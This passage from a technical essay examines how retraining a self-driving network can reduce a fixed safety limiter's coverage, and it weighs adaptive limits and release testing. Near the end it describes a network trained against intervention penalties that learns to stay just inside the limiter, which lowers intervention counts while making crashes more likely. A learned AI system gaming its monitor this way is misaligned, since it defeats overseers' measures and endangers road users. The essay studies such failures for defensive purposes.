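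Measuring coverage directly is difficult too, because a mature network's crashes are too rare for developers to count. They could instead damage the network on purpose and count how many of the resulting mistakes the limiter catches. According to Popov and Strigini, this method can work for hardware faults caused by radiation, since stronger radiation produces more faults of the same kinds. But an artificial design fault may have little in common with the real ones. The same objection applies to using coverage measured with an old network for a new one.

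### The CARLA experiment

Terrosi and colleagues tested for the effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their learned function was a single network that handled everything from perception to steering and speed. They trained it by reinforcement learning and saved it at five stages of training, as versions C1 to C5.

The limiter, called a safety monitor in the paper, used no machine learning. It compared two successive scans from a simulated LiDAR, which the network did not use, to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object. If the object came within braking distance, the limiter triggered emergency braking.

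For each of 150 starting points, the researchers created a route through 15 other locations. They combined every route with four traffic conditions and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 scenarios for each version. The default traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other conditions doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each version first drove every scenario without the limiter until it crashed or arrived. The simulator then replayed the recorded actions with the limiter running. Alerts more than two seconds before the crash had no effect on the car and counted as false alarms. An alert in the last two seconds made the car brake, and the researchers checked whether it still crashed. If earlier alerts had also made the car brake, a false alarm might have slowed it so that it never met the hazard, and the two runs would not have been comparable.

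C2 and C5 were the two safest versions without the limiter. The table gives their crashes per kilometre and the limiter's coverage.

| Traffic | Own crashes, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes with limiter, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Pedestrians doubled | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Vehicles doubled | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.1725 → 0.204 |
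| Both doubled | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles and no limiter, C2 crashed 0.69 times per kilometre. The limiter failed to prevent a quarter of these crashes, which left 0.1725 per kilometre. Without the limiter, C5 crashed 0.51 times per kilometre, but the limiter failed to prevent 40% of these crashes, which left 0.204. The further training therefore reduced crashes without the limiter by 26% but increased crashes with it by 18%.

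Averaged over the four conditions, the car crashed 0.154 times per kilometre with C2 and 0.174 times with C5. A developer who measured the coverage with C2 and assumed it still held for C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre with C5, which is 39% too low.

According to Terrosi and colleagues, coverage fell because the network had learned to handle many situations that used to need the limiter, and the hazards it still created were harder for the limiter to deal with. This does not explain the rise in crashes. If training had only removed easy hazards, the number of missed crashes per kilometre would have stayed the same. C5 must have caused more crashes that the limiter could not prevent, either because it made new mistakes or because it met different situations. It could have met different situations because each run ended at the first crash, so a safer network drove further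 along its route.

Other pairs of versions give different results. From C1 to C5, the car became safer in all four conditions even though coverage fell in each. In the condition with doubled vehicles, the network alone crashed slightly more often in C4 than in C3 (0.79 crashes per kilometre, up from 0.76), but the car crashed slightly less often (0.213, down from 0.220) because coverage rose by two points.

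The study gives no error margins. Each version drove 600 scenarios per condition, with at most one crash per scenario, so the 4% rise in default traffic could easily be due to chance. The rises in the other conditions were 14% to 18%. All the rises come from the same two networks, produced by a single course of training.

### When the car becomes safer

The car becomes safer if the function's own crash rate falls by a larger factor than the missed share, $1-c$, rises. With subscripts 1 and 2 for the old and new versions, the condition is

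$$\frac{r_1}{r_2} > \frac{1-c_2}{1-c_1}$$

With twice as many vehicles in traffic, the network's own crashes fell by a factor of 1.35 between C2 and C5, but the share of them that the limiter missed rose by a factor of 1.6. The limiter covered 60% of these crashes at C5, below the 66% needed to keep the car's overall crash rate unchanged, so the car crashed more often. In default traffic, the network's own crashes fell by a factor of 3.3 between C1 and C5 and the missed share rose by a factor of 1.8, so the car crashed less often.

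This condition is harder to check when the limiter is very good, because the carmaker needs to know the coverage of each new version very precisely. If coverage falls from 99% to 98%, the missed share doubles, and the network has to halve its own crash rate to keep the car as safe as before. A fall from 76% to 75% raises the missed share by only 4%.

### How far the result applies

Terrosi and colleagues say their experiment proves that the effect exists but does not show how common it is in real cars. Their network was immature, and even C5 alone crashed about once every two to three kilometres. This made crashes easy to count, but the experiment does not show what happens when a good network improves further.

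Their limiter also could not cause crashes, because it braked only when a crash was two seconds away. On the road, braking on a false alarm can lead to a rear-end collision. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a better network could make this worse by learning bold manoeuvres that trigger emergency braking even though it would complete them safely. The study did not consider how severe the crashes were, so a bump against a fence counted the same as hitting a pedestrian.

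No replication seems to have appeared since 2022. The closest later evidence comes from outside driving. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested monitors that read a model's internal activations, for instance to detect personal data in text. After further training of the model, 43–54% of the tested combinations of monitor and network layer performed much worse, and about one in seven had become unusable. The training had changed the signals that the monitors read, which is a different cause from the one in CARLA. The driving monitor that compares patterns of active neurons with those from training would be vulnerable to this, but a limiter with its own LiDAR would not.

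Some theory suggests the opposite. *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs* (Bishop, 2015) models how testing affects the share of one program's faults that also occur in another, written by a separate team for the same task. The share stays about the same if both teams remove faults in the same order and that order is unrelated to how common the faults are, but it is likely to fall if the teams test in different ways. Bishop also cites experiments with large numbers of programs from a programming contest. As the researchers discarded the least reliable programs, the benefit of using a pair levelled off at about a hundredfold, which suggests that the two programs still shared roughly one failure in a hundred.

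A learned function and its limiter differ from such a pair in several ways, but the model shows that improvement need not reduce coverage. If retraining removes mistakes regardless of whether the limiter catches them, and adds no new ones, coverage should stay roughly constant. Training on the limiter's own alerts does not meet the first condition.

### Training on the limiter's own alerts

Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether using the limiter's alerts as training data would make the loss of coverage worse. One reason to think it would is that the alerts provide examples only of hazards the limiter detects, so retraining removes the mistakes the limiter catches and leaves those it misses.

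Suppose retraining removes a share $q$ of the caught hazards and changes nothing else. The new coverage is

$$c' = \frac{c\,(1-q)}{1-c\,q}$$

If the limiter's original coverage is 80% and $q$ is 90%, retraining lowers coverage to 29%. In the invented fleet, the crashes the network would cause without the limiter fall from 100 to 28, but the car still has 20 crashes because the loss of coverage exactly cancels the improvement in the network.

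Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, found the same pattern in back-to-back testing, where developers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate whenever the outputs differ. In the worst case, the programs give the same wrong answer whenever both fail on an input, so the test never reveals these failures. Each program then improves only on inputs where the other was already right, so the reliability of the pair stays the same. A limiter that stays inactive during a hazard is in effect a second program giving the same wrong answer as the network, so this worst case fits training on alerts quite well.

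Even then, the retraining has some value. Passengers experience fewer sudden interventions, and if the limiter's sensor fails, the network alone causes 28 crashes instead of 100. The crash rate of a car with a working limiter does not reflect these benefits.

The main argument for training on alerts is that a network may apply what it learns to other situations. If it learns from lorry examples to brake earlier whenever a gap closes quickly, it may also brake earlier for motorcycles. If this prevented a quarter of the missed crashes, the fleet's total would fall from 20 to 15, even though coverage would remain far below 80%.

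Retraining can also introduce mistakes. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), researchers retrained a camera-based controller for aircraft on a runway, using situations where it was known to fail. The retrained controller failed much less often on the training runway. On another runway, it did better in some areas and worse in others, and the researchers attribute the decline to forgetting. If the limiter can't correct such mistakes, retraining can make the car less safe.

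In the closest driving experiment, Kuutti and colleagues retrained a network on the interventions of its safety cages but did not test it afterwards without the cages, so the effect of retraining on coverage is unknown.

Training on alerts therefore seems likely to reduce coverage, but this alone is a poor reason to avoid it. The training should be judged by how many crashes the limiter still misses, which depends on whether the wider benefits outweigh the new mistakes. Developers can make a net benefit more likely by also training on hazards that the limiter did not detect, taken from collisions or driver takeovers. In the fleet example, eliminating 10 of the 20 missed hazards would halve the car's crashes and raise coverage to 89%, while eliminating all 80 caught hazards would prevent no crashes.

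### Limiters that catch everything

A limiter that prevents every crash has 100% coverage with any network, so retraining cannot reduce its coverage. In *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2010) analyse such systems, where one part is complicated and presumably has faults, while the other is so simple and thoroughly analysed that engineers can plausibly claim it is perfect. The safety argument then depends on how confident engineers are in that claim, and they do not need to measure coverage again for each new network.

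In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) simulated a learned controller steering a simple vehicle to a goal past ten round obstacles. A limiter corrects any command that would leave too little braking distance. They trained five controllers and then changed the vehicle's mass, braking force and acceleration force. With the limiter's old constants, the vehicle had collisions, mostly when it was heavy or had weak brakes. With the correct constants, all five controllers drove without collisions at every setting tested, so the collisions had come from the limiter's outdated assumptions about the vehicle rather than from what the controllers had learned.

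This simulation gave the limiter the exact position of every obstacle, and the obstacles did not move. A real limiter has to detect a motorcycle before it can apply its rule, and a proof of the rule does not cover detection. The result still depends on the network when the limiter's rule does not cover a hazard or its sensors cannot detect it.

### Testing the network and limiter together

Intervention logs are a poor substitute for measuring the car's crash rate. With twice as many vehicles, successful interventions fell by 41%, from 0.52 per kilometre with C2 to 0.31 with C5, while crashes rose by 18%. A carmaker that looked only at its log might conclude that the car had improved. A rise in interventions can also be misleading. Stolz and colleagues found that their limiter intervened more often when the vehicle was lighter or could accelerate harder, although the controllers reached the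 goal about as often or more often.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to assess the network and the limiter together after every change to the network, which takes far more work than testing each part separately. Paired runs help because they show which crashes the limiter misses as well as how many. If a new version has fewer lorry crashes but more motorcycle crashes, developers can see the problem even when the total has barely changed.

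This requirement is harder to meet for cars that learn onboard. Each change to the weights could alter the coverage, which the car cannot measure on the road without allowing crashes.

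## Whether the safety envelope itself should adapt

According to premise 4, fixed limits restrict an improved system to what the earlier version could do. The obvious remedy is to relax the limits as the network improves.

However, a better network is a poor reason to relax this particular limit. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) calls the constants in the minimum-gap rule static parameters, and none of them depends on how well the network drives. The braking rates depend on the two cars and the road. The response time depends on the system that does the emergency braking, which here consists of the limiter, its own sensor and the brakes. The faster reaction that would shorten the gap from 79 m to 65 m therefore has to come from the limiter or the brakes.

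Premise 4 is therefore wrong about this limiter if "better" means a better network, but right if it means stronger brakes, a faster limiter or more grip than the developers assumed. These shorten the safe gap, but a fixed limiter still enforces the longer one.

### The case against fixed limits

Grip varies most, and engineers describe it by the friction coefficient $\mu$, the largest braking force that the tyres can transfer to the road divided by the car's weight. A car can brake at no more than about $\mu \times 9.8$ m/s². *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) gives typical values of 0.7 to 0.9 for dry roads, 0.4 to 0.7 for wet roads and 0.2 to 0.4 for icy ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLM-CASE* that constants cautious enough for ice severely restrict a car on dry asphalt, while those chosen for asphalt are unsafe on ice.

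Mario Trapp, who directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, makes the same complaint in *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023). He compares RSS to the light barriers that guard industrial machines and argues that its maximum braking value should differ between dry roads, heavy rain and snow. He proposes instead adaptive safety control, a component that changes the car's safety mechanisms to suit the situation while keeping the remaining risk acceptable.

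In the simplest version, engineers prepare several variants of a safety mechanism during development and specify when each is valid. The vehicle then checks the conditions and activates the matching variant. Trapp's example is a small driverless bus in a crowd. Above 5 km/h, it stops as soon as pedestrians get too close. That rule would keep it from setting off from a standstill, so it then uses a second rule, under which it checks whether people are paying attention and creeps into the gaps they leave. Engineers write both rules and decide what risk is acceptable.

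*Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025) goes further and moves part of the risk analysis into the car. Trapp's example is a cruise controller that accelerates by mistake. This hazard has integrity level C at a pedestrian crossing in a city but only B on a motorway, and developers today apply the stricter level everywhere. In his design, the car estimates how far its current situation counts as city, motorway, rain or high speed, and derives the rating from that. However, *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) notes that ISO 26262 forbids developers to divide situations so finely that the required level drops inappropriately. Developers using Trapp's design would have to show that its changing ratings don't have this effect.

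Trapp also objects that limiters mix comfort with safety by assuming the car brakes only as hard as passengers find comfortable. Assuming the hardest braking physically possible would cut a braking distance in his slides from 24.1 m to 9.6 m. These distances match a car braking from 50 km/h at 4 m/s² and 10 m/s², respectively. Braking at 10 m/s² needs a friction coefficient of about 1.0, which is above the typical range for dry roads, so the real reduction would be smaller.

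Garikapati, Liu and Huo (2024) take a different approach in *Systematic Selective Limits Application Using Decision-Making Engines to Enhance Safety*. Limits are usually written into a vehicle's firmware, where they stay for the life of the product. In the paper's design, a decision engine identifies the driving scenario and picks one of four profiles of limits. A cloud database stores which profile belongs to which scenario, as a reference or a backup for the engine. They applied the method to variations of driving in rain and left the comparison of different engines to future work.

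These proposals show how a car could choose its limits but give little evidence that it would choose well. Trapp argues from worked examples, and sorting rain scenarios into profiles does not measure crashes.

### The case for fixed limits

The limiter is trustworthy because it is simple, independent of the network and unchanging. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) gives a proof for a safety controller that keeps to one lane. Like the proofs of the minimum-gap rule, this proof still holds after developers retrain the controller that the safety controller checks.

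Fixed limits also suit established practice. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) states that traditional safety engineering depends on deterministic behaviour, which makes a system testable, and that certification requires a complete and correct specification before the system operates. A fixed gap rule can meet these conditions, but Rueß and Burton doubt that learned systems can.

The proof guarantees less once a learned component supplies one of its constants. In *VLM-CASE*, a vision-language model uses the front-camera image to label the road as dry, wet or snowy and to classify the weather, daylight and artificial lighting. A fixed mapping turns these labels into grip and visibility values, which set an envelope based on RSS. A conventional controller then drives within that envelope. In CARLA, this system completed every trial and outperformed a conventional controller, so adapting the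 envelope can improve safety as well as speed.

Its guarantee still depends on the labels. The model has no label for ice without snow, and it updates its output every two seconds, in which time a car at 30 m/s travels 60 m. If the driving network uses the same camera, low sun could make the network miss a stationary car at the same time as the limiter misses a wet surface.

Shared training data creates a similar weakness. If the fleet's recordings contain few motorcycles, a network trained on those recordings will handle motorcycles badly, and a limiter trained on the same recordings may not detect the network's errors. Motorcycle cut-ins are already what the limiter misses most often, and this training could make it miss more of them.

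### Three designs called "adaptive"

The argument for fixed limits applies with very different force to three designs that all go by the name "adaptive".

| Design | What changes | What developers establish first | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a limit | Which of several finished limits applies | Each limit is safe under its stated conditions | The car misjudges the conditions |
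| Refining a parameter | A measured value inside a fixed rule | One proof covers every permitted value | The measurement or the model behind it is wrong |
| Retraining the monitor | The rule for raising an alarm | Test results for one version | The new version misses what the old one caught |

Trapp's prepared variants and the four profiles of Garikapati and colleagues are selected limits. The envelope in *VLM-CASE* is also a selected limit, because the model can return only a finite set of labels and developers could check the limit for each combination of labels. The choice between the limits is learned.

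### Refining a parameter inside a proof

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, prove a limiter safe before anyone knows the exact properties of the vehicle. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point $e$. If the train is at position $x$ with speed $v$ and can certainly brake at a rate $b$, it is safe as long as

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le e$$

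The difficulty is $b$. When the controller commands an acceleration $u$, the train actually accelerates at $\theta u + \varphi$, and nobody knows $\theta$ or $\varphi$. The limiter therefore works with bounds, a lower one $\underline{\theta}$ and an upper one $\bar{\varphi}$. If the strongest braking command is $B$, the train can count on

$$b = \underline{\theta}B - \bar{\varphi}$$

The method has the following steps.

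1. Developers prove once that the limiter keeps the train safe for any values of the bounds, provided that the bounds are true.
2. The train measures its own acceleration as it runs. The measurements contain random noise of known spread $\sigma$.
3. An inference module combines measurements into a better bound. For a constant that the train measures directly, $n$ equally weighted readings with mean $\bar{m}$ give the lower bound $\bar{m} - \sigma z_\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$. The number $z_\varepsilon$ is chosen so that the bound is false with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$.
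4. The module deducts $\varepsilon$ from a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the developers accept. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing.
5. The limiter adopts the new bound if it is more precise than the old one. The train may then brake later.

Step 3 would destroy the guarantee if it let the train take many readings and keep the most favourable, because these would soon make the brakes appear excellent even if they were not. Feng and colleagues therefore hide the readings from the part that decides which ones to combine, and they forbid reusing a reading in a later control cycle.

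In the Versatile Train case study, a learned controller had to reach a station quickly on tracks whose slope it did not know. The limiter allowed acceleration only if the train could still stop in time. Feng and colleagues compared an adaptive limiter, a fixed one that assumed the steepest permitted slope throughout, and no limiter. The table shows the mean return, where higher is better, and the mean number of crashes over three training runs.

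| Limiter | Return, uneven track and precise sensor | Return, even track and noisy sensor | Crashes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 9.5 | 103 and 94 |
| Fixed | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0 |

The adaptive limiter recovered about four fifths of the return lost under the fixed limiter on the uneven track, and nearly nine tenths on the even track. The controller under the fixed limiter received the same kind of slope information, so the information alone did not help while the limit was fixed. This is the best evidence for premise 4, although it comes from simulated trains that behaved exactly as the model assumed.

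The proof work seems manageable. Across four case studies, the method generated 32 proof obligations, and software proved 27 of them with little or no human guidance. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can prove each of the other five in under an hour.

A road is harder to model than a railway. Railway slope changes gradually, so the limiter can assume a maximum change per metre, and a measurement becomes less informative as the train moves away from where it was taken. Road grip can drop within a metre, for instance where a dry road meets an icy bridge, and a safety proof that assumed gradual change would not hold there.

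### Retraining the monitor

A gap rule doesn't respond to a car in the next lane until it cuts in, but a learned monitor might detect the danger sooner. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes one built for Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The monitor is a small neural network that reads the messages passing between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software. It uses the latest five sets of messages, which cover a quarter of a second of driving, to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds.

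The software then improves the monitor by generating more training scenarios near those where the monitor makes mistakes. It picks an earlier simulated scenario and measures the monitor's errors on it and its neighbours. If the errors are large or vary a lot, it tends to generate another scenario nearby; otherwise, it tends to pick one at random from the whole range. The monitor retrains after every 20 new scenarios. All of this takes place in CARLA, so EvoEye retrains offline, not on the road.

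Cheng and colleagues used two situations: a motorway where six other vehicles cut in and brake, and a junction without traffic lights for turning cars. For each, they trained the first version on six hours of randomly generated runs and gave each retraining method another six hours. They set the alarm thresholds to produce false alarms in about 5% of safe moments in a separate set of runs. For the last three seconds before a crash, the table shows the percentage of moments at which each monitor raised an alarm.

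| Monitor | Motorway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0 | 2.0 |
| Time to collision | 0 | 35.0 |
| Autoencoder that detects unusual messages | 11.1 | 23.4 |
| EvoEye, first version | 48.9 | 64.8 |
| Retrained on random scenarios | 42.6 | 69.5 |
| Retrained on scenarios from AVFuzzer, a search for crashes | 39.9 | 65.8 |
| EvoEye, retrained on its own errors | 56.4 | 75.0 |

The comparison puts RSS at a disadvantage because an RSS alarm means that a crash would follow if the car ahead braked as hard as it could, not that a crash is three seconds away. Even so, the learned monitor caught many dangers that the simple rules missed.

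The middle rows matter most for anyone who wants to retrain a limiter. On the motorway, six more hours of random scenarios and six hours of searching for crashes each made the monitor worse. The best version caught 31.2% of the dangerous motorway moments that the first version had missed. If those moments came from the same test runs, the figures imply that it also missed about a sixth of those that the first version had detected.

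EvoEye only raises alarms, and a limiter that braked on every one would be dangerous. The first version warned at some point in all 25 motorway runs that ended in a crash, but its reported precision implies that it also warned in 42 of the 50 runs that did not. EvoEye also depends heavily on Apollo, because it reads Apollo's messages. If Apollo fails to detect a motorcycle, EvoEye receives no message about it.

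### From 79 m to 39 m

For the cruise controller, the shorter gap is justified if the car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². That requires good brakes and a friction coefficient of at least 0.61, which dry roads normally provide but many wet ones do not. The 79 m limit also assumes a coefficient of at least 0.41, so it does not cover the worst case. If the car could brake at only 3 m/s² on an icy patch while the car ahead still had good grip, it would need a gap of 119 m.

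*Selecting a limit* would mean releasing both gaps, with the 39 m gap valid only on dry roads and with brakes that have passed a test. The car then needs evidence that the road ahead is dry. Cameras can look ahead but can misjudge the surface. Estimates from the car's own wheels describe the road it is already on, as Yang and colleagues note. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) proposes roadside units that collect data from passing vehicles and maintain a range of grip values for their section of road. The method leaves out straight sections, including bridges that ice over, although both are common on motorways.

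*Refining a parameter* would mean starting at 79 m and letting the car measure its own braking. Suppose its brakes achieve 6.5 m/s², each reading has a noise of 0.5 m/s², and the developers accept a one-in-ten-million chance that the guaranteed value is too high. A single reading would then guarantee only 3.9 m/s², less than the value already used in the limiter. If the readings average 6.5 m/s², the car needs 28 of them to guarantee 6 m/s². The readings must come from hard braking, because a gentle stop at 2 m/s² shows only that the car can brake at least that hard. Workshop or track tests could supply such readings for the brakes, but not for the road surface the car will drive on tomorrow.

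*Retraining a monitor* offers the weakest argument for the shorter gap. The longer gap protects against the driver ahead braking as hard as possible, and field data contain few examples of this. A monitor trained on a million uneventful kilometres at a 50 m gap would rate that gap as harmless. The monitor would be more useful as an alarm for cut-ins, alongside the gap rule.

Overestimating the road's grip can cause a collision. Suppose the limiter allows a gap of 39 m on the assumption that the cruise car can brake at 6 m/s², but the wet road permits only 4 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at the worst moment, the cruise car hits it at about 18 m/s (65 km/h). If the road permits 5.5 m/s², so that the friction coefficient was overestimated by only 0.05, the impact speed is still 9 m/s.

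It is dangerous to overestimate the cruise car's grip. Groß and colleagues explain that it is also dangerous to underestimate the grip of the car ahead, because that car may then stop sooner than expected. Using a single estimate for both cars can therefore make the gap too short. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 for both, the formula gives a required gap of only 21 m, since both would brake equally badly. If the car ahead reaches a drier patch and brakes at 8 m/s², the gap needs to be 57 m. It is safer to use the estimate only for the cruise car and keep assuming the hardest braking for the car ahead.

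Groß and colleagues describe two ways to handle an uncertain estimate. A supervisor replaces the estimate with the worst case whenever the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so the cruise controller would return to 79 m whenever its sensors gave conflicting readings of the road. A margin selector instead picks a value cautious enough to keep the chance of a dangerous error acceptable, which might be 55 m in the same situation.

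### Tightening at once, loosening by release

A cautious compromise would let a car tighten its limits at once but loosen them only through a controlled update. None of the works discussed here proposes this rule. Diemert and Weber come closest, requiring that some adaptations may add operating conditions but not remove them. The limiter of Feng and colleagues does the reverse with constants such as $\theta$, becoming only more permissive as measurements accumulate.

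A needlessly tight limit can be dangerous if the limiter enforces it by braking. Rueß and Burton point out that wrongly executed emergency braking might itself cause severe harm. The rule leaves out this danger because it assumes that a needlessly tight limit only causes delay, and that lives are at risk only when a limit is too loose.

Suppose the cruise car is following at 45 m, with a minimum gap of 39 m, when rain begins and the limiter switches to the constants that give a 79 m minimum. The car is now 34 m too close. Another driver is tailgating 10 m behind it and looks away for three seconds before braking at 4 m/s². The required gap shrinks as the cruise car slows, so the car does not have to fall back all the way to 79 m.

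| | Limiter brakes at 4 m/s² | Limiter brakes at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the gap is long enough | 1.0 s | 3.6 s |
| Speed lost | 4.1 m/s | 3.6 m/s |
| Room the tailgater needs | 12 m | 6 m |
| Result behind | Collision | No collision |

The firm response causes a crash that would not have happened under the old limit. The gentle response avoids the crash but leaves the car too close to the vehicle ahead for another 2.5 seconds. If hard stops ahead happen once an hour, as in the simulated tests by Kuutti and colleagues, the chance of one during that time is about 1 in 1,400. The car can therefore adopt the tighter limit at once and adjust to it gently, unless the vehicle ahead is already braking.

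It also helps if the network has advance information about changing conditions. Trapp proposes a last line of defence that outputs an alertness value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. A separate driving function, which can use machine learning and cloud data, adjusts its behaviour to keep the value low. Given a forecast of rain, it could increase the gap to the vehicle ahead before the limiter needed to brake. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* adapts its threshold to traffic density but assumes that a feasible fallback action exists. That assumption is most likely to fail when the threshold tightens suddenly.

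Taken literally, the rule would also make the car switch to 79 m in the rain and keep that limit on dry roads until the next release. In a workable version, developers would set the loosest limit at release, along with the evidence that the car needs before using it. The limit could then tighten or loosen within that range. The two released gaps would satisfy this version, and so would a parametric proof, because developers verify the whole range in advance.

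Even the revised rule does not work for a retrained monitor, because nobody can say whether a new version is tighter or looser. The best EvoEye version caught more dangers overall but apparently missed some that its predecessor had caught. Each new version of such a monitor therefore needs its own release, with tests as demanding as those for the network it monitors.

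## Testing and releasing a retrained version

In a controlled update, before a retrained network reaches customers' cars, developers have to show that the new version fixes the failures that led to the retraining, that it still handles everything the old version handled, and that the car is safe when the new version runs under its actual limiter. They have to show the last of these separately because the limiter may catch a smaller share of the new network's mistakes.

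### Six stages of a release

Developers can divide the work into six stages and decide in advance what would stop the release at each one.

An *impact analysis* lists everything the change could affect. In ordinary code, engineers can trace which functions use the altered lines. Retraining can alter every weight, so they have to start from the network's outputs instead. For example, if the lane-change software reads the acceleration that the cruise network plans, that software needs new tests even though nobody edited it. The analysis also covers the safety case, where some claims may rest on measurements of the old network. The release stops if an affected component has no test or if the evidence for a claim no longer applies.

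*Regression tests* check that a change has not broken something that used to work. Developers run the old and new versions through the same simulated scenarios and compare the results scenario by scenario. Suppose the old cruise network passes 940 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 950. The new version may have fixed 10 failures and added none, or it may have fixed 25 and added 15. The total is the same in both cases, but in the second, the 15 new failures should stop the release until developers have dealt with them.

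Developers also need to test new scenarios based on the logged events, such as a motorcycle cutting in faster, from the other side, or in rain. They run each scenario with and without the limiter. If the new version crashes with the limiter on in a scenario where the old version avoided a crash, they don't release it.

The third stage is to *replay the logged events* with the new network in control. Events from the training data prove little, because the network may have memorised them, so developers need to hold some back. Even if the new version handles 20 out of 20 held-back events, its true failure rate on such events could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The replay should also include false interventions, because a network that now brakes for slow lorries may also have started to brake under sign gantries. If the network repeats a failure or brakes needlessly, developers send it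 back for more training.

Before this stage, developers have tested the new version only in situations they chose. In *shadow mode*, it runs alongside the active version on real roads without controlling the vehicle. The limiter can check both versions' proposals over the same kilometres, so differences in weather and traffic do not distort the comparison. The release stops if the new version's proposals breach the limits more often than the active version's, or if reviewers cannot explain why the two versions disagree. However, shadow mode does not test the new version in situations that only its own driving would create. For example, if the active version keeps a gap of 60 m, the new version is not tested at the 41 m gap it would have produced.

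In a *staged release*, a small part of the fleet receives the new version first. The farther those cars drive, the more likely they are to reveal a defect. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was driving about 2 million miles (3.2 million km) a week in late 2025. If a new defect appeared once per 100,000 km, 1% of such a fleet would need about nine weeks to have a 95% chance of encountering it, and 10% would need about one week. The company should set the thresholds for halting the rollout before it starts, when nobody has results to defend yet.

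The last stage is *monitoring and rollback*. The company keeps watching the whole fleet and returns the cars to the old version if a threshold is crossed. It should also restore the limiter settings it tested with that version. Rollback removes only defects the update introduced. If every earlier version has the same defect, the company has to restrict where or when its cars drive until it has a fix.

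### How far the cars have to drive

Road data can show whether a new version is better only if enough events occur. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the number of events per kilometre with the old and the new version. If events occur independently, the square root of a count has a variance of about one quarter, whatever the average count is. The distance that each version has to drive is then

$$D = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{2\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1} - \sqrt{\lambda_2}\right)^2}$$

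The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it is real (the power).

If the new version halves an intervention rate of one per 10,000 km, $D$ is about 460,000 km. Over that distance, the old version should produce about 46 interventions and the new one about 23. If the event is a hundred times rarer, the test still needs the same two counts, so the cars have to drive a hundred times as far. The table gives other cases, including crashes in the invented fleet, which has 20 in 10 million km with the limiter on.

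| Event | Old rate | Change to detect | Distance per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 1 per 10,000 km | Down by half | 460,000 km |
| Intervention | 1 per 10,000 km | Down by 10% | 15 million km |
| Rarer event | 1 per million km | Down by half | 46 million km |
| Crash with limiter | 1 per 500,000 km | Down by half | 23 million km |
| Crash with limiter | 1 per 500,000 km | Up by 18% | 264 million km |

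A fleet of Waymo's size in late 2025 would cover 460,000 km in a day and 46 million km in about 14 weeks. The last row matters most for deciding whether to stop a release. The simulated car showed an 18% rise in heavy traffic after further training, and the same fleet would need more than a year and a half with each version to detect a rise that large. By then, the company would probably have released several newer versions, so tests before the release have to find most of the harm a new version could do.

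These distances are also underestimates, because events often come in groups. If six cars brake falsely under the same new gantry on the same day, the six log entries provide about as much information as one. If all events came in groups of six, the cars would have to drive six times as far.

### Intervention counts as a measure

Interventions are an appealing measure because they are common. The invented fleet has 2,080 of them in 10 million km, so testers could detect a halving of the intervention rate after about 220,000 km per version, compared with 23 million km for a halving of the crash rate. The car already records interventions, and testers can count them without anyone being hurt.

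The number of limiter interventions is misleading if the new version has learned to stay just inside the limit. Suppose the limiter enforces a minimum gap of 39 m at 30 m/s, and the old network usually follows at 60 m. Once per 10,000 km, another driver cuts in so closely that the limiter brakes. The new network follows at a steady 41 m, which leaves other drivers less room to cut in, so interventions fall by half.

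On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs a gap of 55 m. The old version leaves 5 m more than that. The new version leaves only 41 m, and if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, the new version may hit it at about 12 m/s (43 km/h). The limiter would never count the 41 m gap as a breach before the emergency, because its formula still assumes dry-road braking.

Penalising interventions during training can produce this behaviour, so a low intervention count afterwards shows mainly that the training worked. The count can also fall because developers loosened the limiter or the cars drove on easier roads, so a fair comparison needs the same limiter and similar driving.

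Developers can learn more from the same recordings by measuring how much room the car usually leaves. In the example, a plot of following distances would show that the typical gap had shrunk from 60 m to 41 m. They can also count collisions, driver takeovers and hard braking by the vehicle behind. None of these is a complete measure, but a network that has learned to satisfy the limiter is less likely to do well on all of them by accident.

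### Continuous safety engineering

A company that retrains every few weeks has to repeat all this work each time. Software companies with frequent releases use DevOps, a way of working that joins development and operation in one continuous cycle. Several groups have tried to build the car industry's safety work into such a cycle.

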